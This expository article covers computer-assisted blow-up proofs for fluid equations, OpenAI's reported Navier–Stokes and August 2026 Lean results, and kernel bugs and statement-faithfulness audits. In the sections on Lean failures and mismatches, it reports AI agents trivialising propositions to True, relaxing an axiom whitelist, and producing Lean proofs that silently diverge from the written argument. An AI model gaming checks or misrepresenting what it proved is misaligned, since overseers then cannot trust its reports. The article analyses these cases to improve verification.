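This proves that the flow blows up, but not that an exact self-similar profile exists. Chen and Hou call the blow-up "nearly self-similar" and say that constructing an exact smooth profile remains open. Chen (2026) works with exact profiles in *Asymptotically Self-Similar Blowup for 3D Incompressible Euler with $C^{1, 1/3-}$ Velocity I*, but for less smooth initial velocities.

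### Why the stability bound is the hard part

A better computer or a longer run can usually reduce ε. But halving λ divides the largest acceptable residual by four, and if λ is not positive, no positive residual is small enough.

Chen and Hou (2026), in *Analytic finite-rank corrections for singularly weighted estimates in a computer-assisted proof*, use a simplified model to show why λ might not be positive. Close to the singular point, a disturbance in the density gradient grows at a rate of about 0.5, while the flow carries it away from the point at about the same rate. Along the wall, a disturbance proportional to x, the distance from the singular point, neither grows nor shrinks at a fixed place because the two effects cancel, but one proportional to x³ shrinks by a factor of e per unit of rescaled time.

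They therefore measured disturbances by dividing them by roughly the cube of the distance from the point, which makes the decay visible. This measure works only for disturbances that vanish like x³ near the point, but the equations guarantee only x², and small numerical errors would also break the condition. Chen and Hou removed the unwanted terms with exact formulas, because a function that is merely very small near the point could still have infinite size under this measure.

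The velocity is harder to handle, because its value at each point depends on the vorticity everywhere. Standard theorems bound this dependence, but their constants are usually not explicit and are not sharp enough here. Chen and Hou derived sharper constants using optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move material. For some of the smoother terms, they computed approximate solutions over time with rigorous error bounds.

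This reduced stability to a finite list of explicit inequalities, which the computer-assisted second part of the proof (2023) confirms. The computer does not check the argument that these inequalities imply blow-up. That argument takes up most of the first part, which is more than 150 pages long, and a reader has to follow it or trust others who have.

### Candidates from neural networks

The singularity that Chen and Hou studied is stable, in the sense that nearby starting flows with the same symmetry also blow up. An unstable one requires infinitely precise starting conditions, so an ordinary simulation drifts away from it. Many researchers expect that any singularities of the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations without a boundary are unstable. (The Navier–Stokes equations add viscosity, and the next section covers OpenAI's blow-up proof of September 2026.)

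In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025), Wang, Bennani and colleagues searched directly for unstable profiles using *physics-informed neural networks*, which take a position as input and return the solution's value there. The team included Tristan Buckmaster, Gómez-Serrano and researchers at Google DeepMind. Training adjusts the network to reduce the residual. The networks were small, with at most tens of thousands of parameters, and their architecture incorporated the known symmetries and the behaviour at large distances. For some profiles, a second network learned to correct the first network's remaining error.

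They studied three equations. The Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos (CCF) equation is a one-dimensional model of fluid flow. The incompressible porous media (IPM) equation describes fluid moving through material such as soil, and the Boussinesq equations are the ones described above, again with a boundary. For each, the network had to find both a profile and a scaling rate s. The solution blows up at time 1, and its width shrinks like (1 − t)^(1+s) as t approaches 1. Smooth profiles seem to exist only for isolated values of s.

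| Equation | Profile | Order of the largest residual found |
|---|---|---|
| CCF | Stable and first unstable | 10⁻¹³ |
| CCF | Second unstable | 10⁻⁷ |
| IPM | Stable | 10⁻¹¹ |
| IPM | First unstable | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| IPM | Second and third unstable | 10⁻⁸ or smaller |
| Boussinesq | Stable and first three unstable | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

This was a large improvement over an earlier network for the Boussinesq equations, which had an error of about 10⁻³. *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025) later improved the accuracy for profiles with steep gradients and confirmed a fourth unstable IPM solution numerically.

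There is also good evidence that the profiles are not numerical artifacts. Wang and colleagues found that the nth unstable profile has n directions in which disturbances grow, as theory suggests. For the Boussinesq equations, the profiles' scaling rates roughly follow s = 1 + 1/(1.4187n + 1.0863). At n = 0, the stable case, the formula gives s = 1.92 and a width that shrinks like (1 − t)^2.92, in agreement with Chen and Hou.

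But the residuals in the table are maxima over a dense grid of points, not proven bounds. A residual of sin(1000πx), for example, would be zero at every multiple of 0.001 and reach 1 in between. Wang and colleagues had a milder form of this problem in training, where penalising only the residual could produce spiky solutions that were accurate only near the training points. They also penalised the residual's derivatives, which helps but doesn't replace an interval bound.

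### Which candidates have become proofs

Chen and Hou proved blow-up near the stable Boussinesq profile, starting from their own numerical solution rather than a neural network's. Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that work on the first unstable CCF profile had led to a rigorous proof, but the manuscript was still in preparation. As of late 2026, no proof for that or any other unstable candidate in the table appears to have been published. *On the non-uniqueness of solutions of the axi-symmetric swirl-free Navier-Stokes equations, II* (2026) lists several computer-assisted proofs in fluid mechanics, all based on classical numerical methods, and describes neural networks as "another promising route".

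Chen and Hou's argument does not carry over directly to an unstable profile, because some disturbances grow and λ cannot be positive for all of them. The fixed-point method can still work. If x changes at the rate x² − 2, it moves away from √2 after the slightest disturbance, but the check above still locates √2 because it only requires the slope to be far enough from zero. Even after an exact unstable profile was found, a problem would remain, because the profile has infinite energy. To get a flow with finite energy, someone would have to cut the profile off at large distances and choose the starting conditions so that the growing disturbances never take over.

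Neural networks may not be necessary for finding candidates. Yang, Amoudruz and Koumoutsakos (2026), in *Discovery of Singularities in Partial Differential Equations Using Adaptive Numerical Discretizations*, used polynomials instead and reduced the residual to about 10⁻⁸ for the Boussinesq equations in a local region. Other researchers have approached blow-up without searching for a self-similar profile. Alpöge and Buckmaster, in *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing*, build a solution across many scales using an external force, and *Finite-time blowup for 2D unforced IPM* (2026) claims blow-up for the porous media equation without an external force. Neither result proves that the neural-network profiles exist.

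The most ambitious candidate is for the Euler equations in all of space, with no wall. Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026), in *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$*, found it with a neural network and converted it to splines, smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, which are easier to bound rigorously. A companion paper, *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$* (2026), reduces stability to a finite set of numerical conditions, but nobody has yet certified that the candidate satisfies them. If it fails one, reducing the residual might not be enough to complete the proof.

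## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof: what the Lean check covers

OpenAI's result for the Navier–Stokes equations has two proofs, one written for people and one in Lean, and they differ. The Lean check is strong evidence that the theorem is true, but it doesn't verify the proof written for people.

### The announcement of 8 September 2026

The equations for an incompressible fluid with viscosity ν are

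∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f,  ∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity, p the pressure and f an external force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof, by an internal AI system, that solutions can blow up. The accompanying paper, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, states that for every ν > 0 there are a force and a flow with these properties:

- The force is smooth and vanishes outside a bounded region of space and time.
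- The fluid starts at rest, and the flow is smooth at every time before 1.
- All the motion stays within a fixed bounded region, and the kinetic energy stays bounded.
- The largest speed in the fluid is unbounded as the time approaches 1.

Consequently, no smooth flow with the same force, the same start and bounded energy exists for all time.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Under (A) and (B), smooth solutions always exist, and under (C) and (D), they can break down. OpenAI's theorem establishes (C), for a fluid that fills all of space, and (D), for a flow that repeats periodically. Both allow an external force. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) points out that most people who speak of the Navier–Stokes problem mean the unforced version, which this result doesn't address.

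Any incompressible flow satisfies the equations if the force f is set to the sum of the other terms, which is the residual from the last section. The difficulty is to find a flow that blows up while its residual stays smooth. OpenAI's flow is a shrinking vortex. With time τ left before blowup, its core has a radius of about τ^(1/2), a height of about τ^(1/2−h) and a speed of about τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The core's volume is then about τ^(3/2−h) and its energy about τ^(1/2−3h), which shrinks to zero even as the speed grows. Just outside the core the residual would become infinite, so the construction adds rapidly oscillating pulses that cancel the infinite part.

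About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 more hours to write and check the Lean version. OpenAI's published repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describes its formal Navier–Stokes results as (C) and (D). That description omits two parts of the paper's theorem, the fluid at rest and the speed that grows without limit.

### From a script to a kernel check

The following small Lean theorem states that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for real x ≥ −1.

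```lean
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. The rest is a script that factors the polynomial and then uses the fact that a square times a nonnegative number is nonnegative.

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type. Most programming languages use types such as "number" and "text" to stop a program from doing things like taking the square root of a word. In Lean, "0 ≤ x³ − x² − x + 1" is a type too, and its values are proofs. A proof of "A and B" is a pair of proofs, and a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A false statement is a type with no values. Lean checks a proof by checking that the value has the type its author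 claims.

Lean turns the script into such a value in a step called *elaboration*. It runs each command and assembles a *proof term*, which spells out every inference. For example, `ring` looks for an algebraic derivation of the factorisation and writes it into the term. The programs that do this are large and may have bugs, but the kernel doesn't rely on them. It checks the finished term, and a wrong step makes the check fail, much as a wrong hint does in an LRAT file.

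The kernel checks the term one piece at a time. The function `mul_nonneg` takes a proof of 0 ≤ a and a proof of 0 ≤ b and returns a proof of 0 ≤ ab. The kernel checks that the first argument proves 0 ≤ (x − 1)² and the second proves 0 ≤ x + 1, so the result proves 0 ≤ (x − 1)²(x + 1). When two expressions look different, the kernel unfolds definitions and computes to check whether they match. Finally, it compares the type it has computed for the whole term with the theorem's statement.

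*A fully Lean-verified quadratic lower bound on the border determinantal complexity* (2026), a paper on algebraic complexity, lists what a reader of its own formal proof must still trust: the kernel, the mathematical definitions and the libraries the proof depends on, but not the scripts.

### Axioms and missing proofs

Every chain of inferences ends in definitions and axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal after a construction groups them together. `Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has at least one member and produces a member without specifying which one.

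The last axiom allows a proof that something exists without giving an example. Together with the other two, it implies that every statement is either true or false, a rule that indirect existence proofs rely on. uda-lab's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean* proves four existence theorems for the generalised Navier–Stokes solutions that Jean Leray introduced in 1934, and reports that each theorem depends on exactly these three axioms. Leray's classical argument uses compactness to obtain a solution as a limit of approximations.

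However, a proof that uses `Classical.choice` may still contain a witness. Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, uses choice throughout its treatment of the real numbers, so even the polynomial theorem above depends on it. When the kernel accepts an existence theorem, readers still don't learn what the object looks like. For OpenAI's result, the picture of a thinning vortex surrounded by pulses comes from the written paper, so that paper's correctness still matters.

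An author can also leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, which stands in for a proof of anything. Lean accepts the file with a warning:

```lean
theorem two_eq_three : 2 = 3 := sorry
#print axioms two_eq_three
-- 'two_eq_three' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

The `#print axioms` command checks a proof's direct and indirect dependencies, so it exposes a `sorry` in an imported lemma that a text search of one file would miss. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) ran it for this reason on every compiled proof from three AI provers. *LLM2Cert* (2026) presents a system that rejects a compiled proof if the command's output contains `sorryAx` or any axiom outside an accepted set.

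### How a file can compile and miss its target

A Lean proof can go wrong in several ways even when its axiom listing is clean. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) gives its AI reviewer a list of them. The file may prove a weaker statement than the agreed one. It may also define its own version of a standard term, such as `IsGreatest`, so that the statement reads the same but means something else.

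An author can also move an unproved claim into the hypotheses. The theorem then has the form "if this claim holds, the result follows", which may be valid and use no extra axioms. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), an account of a large formalisation in computer science, describes such a case. It also reports that an AI agent once relaxed the project's list of permitted axioms, and that an audit caught the change fourteen minutes later. *KAPPA* (2026), which checks proofs in statistics papers, uses a script to report which hypotheses each proof needs.

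The worst failures can be simple. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes using AI agents to translate a verified compiler into Lean. The project's first full audit found that the "whole-project" build had compiled only one top-level file, which imported none of the translated files. It also found that agents had reduced 1,091 propositions to `True`, which is trivial to prove.

The Comparator tool catches most of these faults. The user supplies a challenge file that contains the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator builds the submitted solution in isolation and exports the result as plain data. It then checks that the exported theorem has the same statement and definitions as the challenge, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. It does not check whether the challenge file states the intended theorem, a question covered in the next section. OpenAI's repository includes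 instructions for running Comparator on its proofs.

### Bugs in the kernel

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs in the kernel that let it accept a proof of False, and therefore of any statement. Patrick Hulin found one of them with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug did not affect Comparator, and according to Lean's release notes (2026), an attacker could exploit it only with a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel.

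The other was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The proof, which he produced with AI assistance, contained no `sorry` but exploited a gap in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report, according to their account, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

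That bug worked even under Comparator. A separately written checker called nanoda did not have it, but according to Lean's notes, one proof could exploit both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda, as Kumar demonstrated. A second checker is therefore excellent protection against accidents, because an honest mistake is unlikely to get past two different programs, but it gives less protection against a prover who has studied both.

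A flaw outside the kernel can also make a bad proof look checked. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked because of a bug in a function that cuts up text. OpenAI's repository uses Lean 4.34.0-rc2, which is newer than all three fixes. A kernel bug seems very unlikely to account for the result, although an AI system that keeps revising a file until it compiles is more likely than a human author to stumble on one.

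### Two proofs of the same theorem

In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code. They begin with the polynomial theorem above, for which they gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and treats both factors as nonnegative. Both steps are wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 but the product is −1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x < 1. When asked for this argument in Lean, GPT-6 Astra instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

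We should expect this from a system that revises its translation until Lean accepts it. A faithful translation of the bad proof would never compile, so the system can succeed only by changing the argument. It may also replace a correct argument. In another test, the chatbot received a correct proof about symmetric matrices that began with a change of basis, and returned a valid proof without that step.

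One mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof concerns Lemma 8.6. The lemma takes a smooth function F with average zero on a torus, which is a square with opposite edges joined, and solves

(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F

for φ. The paper bounds the derivatives of φ up to order m using the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem uses order m + 5. It assumes more about F, so it proves less.

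The reason is that the two proofs bound a sum of waves differently. F is a sum of waves with whole-number frequencies k = (k₁, k₂), and solving the equation divides each wave by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This number can be as small as about 1/|k|, so the division can multiply a wave's size by about |k|, and taking m derivatives can multiply it by another |k|^m. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, its waves shrink at least as fast as |k|^−(m+4). The resulting terms then shrink at least as fast as |k|^−3, so their sum converges, because in two dimensions any power beyond 2 is enough. The Lean proof uses a general-purpose bound that sums an inverse fourth power instead, which requires one more derivative.

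The paper's sharper estimate is correct, and checking it takes only a few lines. The only doubtful step is the lower bound on the size of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. Multiplying this expression by k₂ − (√2 + 1)k₁ gives k₂² − 2k₁k₂ − k₁². For nonzero k, this product is a nonzero whole number because √2 is irrational, so its size is at least 1. Since the second factor is at most a constant times |k|, the first is at least a constant divided by |k|, as the estimate requires. The Lean code does not verify this estimate, and the Lean proof reaches the final theorem without it.

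The other mismatch is in the argument as well as the bound. It occurs in the proof that two solutions with the same force and starting conditions must agree, which OpenAI needs to rule out a second, well-behaved flow. Let w be the difference between the two velocities and π the difference between the pressures. Both proofs use a smooth function χ_R to cut off the flow at a distance of about R, then bound the resulting pressure term ∫ π w·∇χ_R. B_R measures the size of w inside the cutoff, A_R measures the size of its gradient, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on R.

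| Version | Bound on the pressure term |
|---|---|
| Paper | (C/R) [(B_R + 1) B_R^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B_R^(3/4)] |
| Lean | C [(B_R^(1/2) + 1)(A_R/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B_R^(3/4)] |

The last terms match, but the others don't. The Lean bound depends on A_R, so it doesn't imply the paper's bound. The pressure depends on the velocity through operators called Riesz transforms. The written proof cites a published theorem that controls these operators on functions whose 3/2 power has a finite integral. The Lean proof needs only the case of functions whose square has a finite integral, which follows almost directly from breaking the function into waves. This approach requires an extra derivative, which is why A_R appears in the Lean bound. The agents may have chosen it because they would otherwise have had to prove the harder theorem in Lean.

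Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They checked two passages by hand and expect more mismatches. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem. The same article reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

That reply is plausible, but if there are two proofs, the kernel has checked only one of them, and the other needs a referee like any other paper. Scientific American wrote on the day of the announcement that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness. This is true of the Lean proof and the theorem, but not of the 166-page proof that people will read.

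The Lean check can't detect a gap in the written proof if the conclusion is still true. But it rules out errors that would make the conclusion false, as many errors in a long proof would. Bastounis and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a correct formal proof gives no information about whether the written one is correct.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

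Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation into Lean is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program ever stops. No algorithm solves the halting problem for all programs.

Their example is a textbook that picks a polynomial p and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This is trivial if N exists. But if p = x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so there is no N and the text makes no sense. A Lean version can still compile, because Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, and the code then uses r = 1 without raising an error.

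They prove that, with at least nine variables x, no algorithm can decide for every polynomial whether N exists, even with an oracle that solves the halting problem. The proof uses a classical theorem that gives, for each computer program, a polynomial that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. N then exists exactly when the program fails to halt on some input, and deciding that is known to be harder than deciding whether the program halts on one given input. Definitions with more alternations of "for all" and "there exists" make the problem harder still, with no upper limit.

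The mathematics appears sound, but the conclusion about translation depends on a strict definition. Bastounis and colleagues require a translator to respond to every possible text with either a faithful translation or a correct statement that none exists. The theorem does not apply to a translator that can say "I don't know". Arguably, it also does not apply to one that writes "if N exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1" and flags the existence of N as something the author still has to prove. A careful human referee would do much the same, and the theorem applies equally to human referees if they follow any algorithm.

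The result also concerns an infinite family of texts. For a single text the answer is yes or no, so some program prints the right answer, even if nobody knows which one. Finding the answer can still be very hard, and for some polynomials the standard axioms of mathematics don't settle it. But an author who defines N this way must prove that N exists, so a translator only has to check that proof.

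The mismatches in OpenAI's proof have a different cause. The agents had to produce a Lean proof of the theorem, and that proof could compile without following the paper. When someone asked GPT-6 Astra to look, it pointed out the mismatch in Lemma 8.6 in under four minutes and the one in the pressure bound just as quickly.

### Acceptance in late 2026

On 11 September the Clay Mathematics Institute said that the problem "has apparently been settled" and that it would deliberately take its time evaluating the proof. Later that month, Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote that independent review of the paper was incomplete, and that the review included checking that the Lean statement matches the mathematical claim. Two papers had by then studied the construction, but both assumed it was correct. At a Royal Society meeting on 29 October, mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument, and Kevin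 Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, said that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

The Clay Institute requires an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers a prize (Techno-Science, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim one.

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper that claims blow-up without an external force, which would answer the question most people have in mind. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that the proof depends on a numerical certificate the pair had not yet released.

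On the same day, Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was checked much more closely than OpenAI's proof seems to have been. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof within a day. They ran several independent checkers on an exported copy, including two, con-leche and con-ron, that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. No comparable certification of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem appears to have been published, and nobody has reported a complete check of the written proof.

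## OpenAI's ten proofs of August 2026: does the formal statement say what was claimed?

A reader who trusts the kernel still has to decide whether a formal statement means what its author claims. OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs on 1 August 2026, and this question led to a public dispute about one of them.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers long-open problems in areas such as sphere packing, error-correcting codes, group theory and lattice cryptography. An internal version of Astra found the arguments, people wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then formalised each one in Lean. OpenAI said the tokens cost roughly $2,000, which Willison (2026) reads as the cost per problem. Willison also points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems the model tried without success.

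The repository keeps the statements separate from the proofs, and each main result has its own challenge file for Comparator. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains, the metadata lists twelve main results, so a reader checking the translation can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The metadata also gives the review status as "agent-reviewed".

### What Connes conjectured

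The fourth result is a counterexample to a conjecture that Alain Connes made in the early 1980s. It is an existence claim: there are two different groups with the same von Neumann algebra.

A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube or the integers under addition. Each element of a countable group G shifts the entries of lists of numbers indexed by G. The *group von Neumann algebra* L(G) consists of all combinations of these shifts, together with certain limits. Connes conjectured that for some groups the algebra determines the group, meaning that if L(G) and L(H) are isomorphic (have the same structure), then G and H are isomorphic too.

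This is false for groups in general. The four two-digit binary numbers form one group when added with carrying and a different group when added without it. With carrying, 01 + 01 = 10, and adding 01 repeatedly gives all four numbers. Without carrying, 01 + 01 = 00. But in both cases the algebra amounts to lists of four complex numbers, multiplied entry by entry.

Connes's conjecture is about groups that satisfy two further conditions:

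- *Infinite conjugacy classes.* The conjugates of an element g are the elements hgh⁻¹. Every element except the identity must have infinitely many of them. This rules out commutative groups, where hgh⁻¹ is always g.
- *Kazhdan's property (T).* Suppose the group acts by generalised rotations on a Hilbert space, and for any finite set of its elements there are unit vectors that they move as little as we like. Then some nonzero vector must stay exactly where it is.

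In *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, Zhou (2026) explains how OpenAI's construction gets around both conditions. Each group combines a commutative group D with a second group H that acts on it. D affects the algebra only through a certain space of points and how H moves them. OpenAI's model found two versions of D for which these spaces match, although one has elements of order four and the other doesn't, as in binary addition with and without carrying. Since H has no elements of finite order apart from the identity, only one of the combined groups has elements of order four, so the two cannot be isomorphic. In *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, Weisstein describes the full result as an infinite family of groups, no two of them isomorphic, that all have the same algebra.

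### The dispute over conjugacy classes

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that within a day, someone published a critique that claimed to have traced the whole Lean development and found that the groups do not have infinite conjugacy classes. A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted it, and commentators identified an apparent error in the critique's group theory. Others questioned its origin, since its stated institution seemed to exist only as a website and the text looked machine-generated. Some people settled the matter for themselves by asking language models which side was right. Four weeks after the release, Kallel and El Louadi considered the dispute unresolved and took no position on the mathematics.

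However, they themselves report that the formal statement in the Lean file includes infinite conjugacy classes as an explicit condition and defines the term in the standard way. The kernel has therefore checked that the groups in the Lean proof satisfy this condition, so the critique is wrong about those groups unless the kernel accepted an invalid proof.

Kallel and El Louadi see more room for doubt. They say the dispute is about whether lemmas proved for one class of group apply to the groups actually used, and that an expert has to decide this. But applying a lemma is a step in the derivation, and the kernel checks every step. The critique could still be right about a fault in the written proof, which the Lean proof need not follow. An expert's time would be better spent on the file's definitions of property (T), the von Neumann algebra and isomorphism, because the kernel can't check whether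 those are right.

The disproof of the conjecture no longer depends on OpenAI's file. Zhou found another pair of groups with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, and personally checked the final proof. Zhou also says OpenAI's groups have both properties, but did not audit the Lean statement. Weisstein treats the conjecture as disproved.

Anthropic hosts a paper with a third pair, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*. ("ICC" stands for infinite conjugacy classes.) Here the disputed condition takes only a few lines to check. An element of the first group is a pair (v, g), where v is a vector of four whole numbers and g is a 4 × 4 matrix from a group called Sp₄(ℤ). Pairs multiply by the rule (v, g)(w, h) = (v + gw, gh). With I for the identity matrix, there are three cases:

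1. If g = −I, conjugating (v, −I) by (m, I) gives (v + 2m, −I), which is different for each of the infinitely many vectors m.
2. If g = I and v is not zero, conjugating by (0, h) gives (hv, I). The matrices h send v to infinitely many different vectors.
3. For any other g, the matrix g already has infinitely many conjugates in Sp₄(ℤ).

The last two cases rely on a standard theorem about such matrix groups, and almost the same argument works for the second group. The argument doesn't check OpenAI's groups, but a reader who accepts the rest of the paper can conclude, without opening a Lean file, that Connes's conjecture is false.

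Zhou adds that specialists had come to see the original conjecture as too broad. In 2023 Cyril Houdayer formulated a narrower version for a class of groups called higher-rank lattices. The new examples do not address that version. As with the external force in the Navier–Stokes problem, a formal statement can match the published conjecture without capturing the question that many specialists now care about.

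### Fifty-six kilobytes of statements

Kallel and El Louadi measured the repository at the end of August. The proofs took up 20.6 MB and the twelve statement files 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. The Connes statement is 223 lines long.

That is little to read, but the twelve files also introduce 218 definitions of their own. A reader can usually trust a definition in Mathlib because many people have used it, but must check a definition that appears in only one file against the standard meaning of the term.

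| Statement file | Its own definitions |
|---|---|
| Spherical codes | 60 |
| Closest vector problem | 40 |
| Connes's conjecture | 22 |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | 3 |
| Non-sofic groups | 3 |

Kallel and El Louadi sensibly recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, but they don't report how many of the 218 had a counterpart in Mathlib. The file has to define any notion the library lacks.

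They also conclude from the "agent-reviewed" label that no human expert checked the statements, but later concede that the label only records what OpenAI wrote down and that someone may have read the files. Their proposal to name, credit and if possible pay the person who checks each formal statement would remove this uncertainty.

### Six kinds of mismatch

Kallel and El Louadi sort the ways a formal statement can fail to express the intended claim into six kinds. Their examples come from the August files and from Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of spheres.

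| Kind of mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| Order of quantifiers | A bound on density contains a constant that may differ from packing to packing, but the intended theorem has one constant for all packings. |
| Substitute target | Flyspeck's theorem is about density in a finite container, and readers must work out for themselves what follows for infinite packings. |
| Local definition | The Connes file defines property (T) itself. |
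| Restricted domain | That definition considers only some Hilbert spaces. |
| Condition met only in form | The groups satisfy the formal condition on conjugacy classes, but perhaps not the intended one. |
| Encoding | The closest vector result uses the file's own versions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. |

Lean sorts types into levels called universes, and the Connes file tests property (T) only on Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group. Part of an audit is deciding whether this restricted domain matters, and Kallel and El Louadi leave that to an expert.

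For a countable group, the definition restricted to Hilbert spaces in the lowest universe gives the same answer as the full one. Suppose that a Hilbert space in a higher universe is a counterexample to property (T). It contains a sequence of unit vectors that the group moves less and less, but no nonzero vector that the group leaves in place. Applying every group element to every vector in the sequence produces only countably many vectors. The subspace they generate has an exact copy in the lowest universe, and that copy is also a counterexample. This argument fits in a paragraph, but writing it requires an understanding of both property (T) and Lean's universes.

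The list has no place for a plain error in a formula. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects 110 unfaithful formal statements from real Lean projects and sorts them by type, with some in more than one category. The most common problem was a wrong domain or assumption, found in 48 statements, followed by a wrong formula or quantity, found in 30. Only eight had a quantifier error. These categories are provisional, but an auditor who used only the six kinds above could easily forget to compare the exponents.

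Some mismatches are public from the start. Qiu and colleagues point out that in a later OpenAI release, one manuscript requires a certain geometric object to be two-dimensional, but the Lean statement omits this condition. The omission is disclosed in the notes that accompany the file.

### Can a tool judge faithfulness?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no tool can check, even in principle, whether a formal statement matches the original claim, because a program can only compare formal statements and the claim is informal. Someone could formalise the claim again and have a program compare the two versions, but the second version would need checking too. They conclude that this regress always ends in a human judgement. The argument goes back to James Fetzer, who wrote in 1988 that a formal proof about a program cannot establish how a physical machine will behave.

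This shows that no formal derivation can prove a statement faithful, but not that tools can't provide evidence or that a human must make the final judgement. A language model can also compare an informal claim with a formal one, though it will make mistakes, as a referee will.

The simplest way to test a new definition is to prove known facts from it. The faulty definition of "composite" in the first section allowed 1 as a factor. Anyone who tried to prove from it that 89 is not composite would have failed and found the error. For the Connes file, one could prove that every finite group has property (T) and that the integers under addition do not.

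Cârstea and Oksanen (2026) used a test of this kind in *Formal proof of an anisotropic Calderón uniqueness theorem*. The Calderón problem is whether measurements on the surface of a body determine what is inside it. OpenAI had released a proof of one version, but no Lean proof. They formalised a special case, for a ball, and fixed the formal statement on 8 October, before the automated proof work began, so nobody could weaken it later to make the proof easier.

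In their theorem, a *metric* describes the inside of the ball, and an *energy* summarises the measurements on its surface. If two metrics always give the same energy, then some smooth change of coordinates turns one into the other. They also have a Lean proof of the easy converse, that changing coordinates does not change the energy.

Together, the two directions are a strong test of the definition of energy. If the formula had used the metric where it needed the inverse, the energy would have depended on the coordinates and the converse would have failed. If the formula had always given zero, the converse would have been trivial, but the main theorem would have been false and could not have been proved. The test could still miss an error in the definition of a metric, because if that definition had allowed only the ordinary flat metric, both directions would have been true but worthless.

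One can catch that sort of error by checking that a theorem's hypotheses allow the cases it is meant to cover. Qiu and colleagues describe a theorem about sums of random amounts, each of which has an average of zero given everything that happened before it. The Lean version at first required each amount to be known in advance. An amount known in advance equals its own average, which here is zero, so the theorem was valid but applied only to sequences of zeros.

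Checking whether anything satisfies the hypotheses would not have exposed this mistake, because a sequence of zeros satisfies them. The check has to use a typical case, such as coin tosses that win or lose a dollar.

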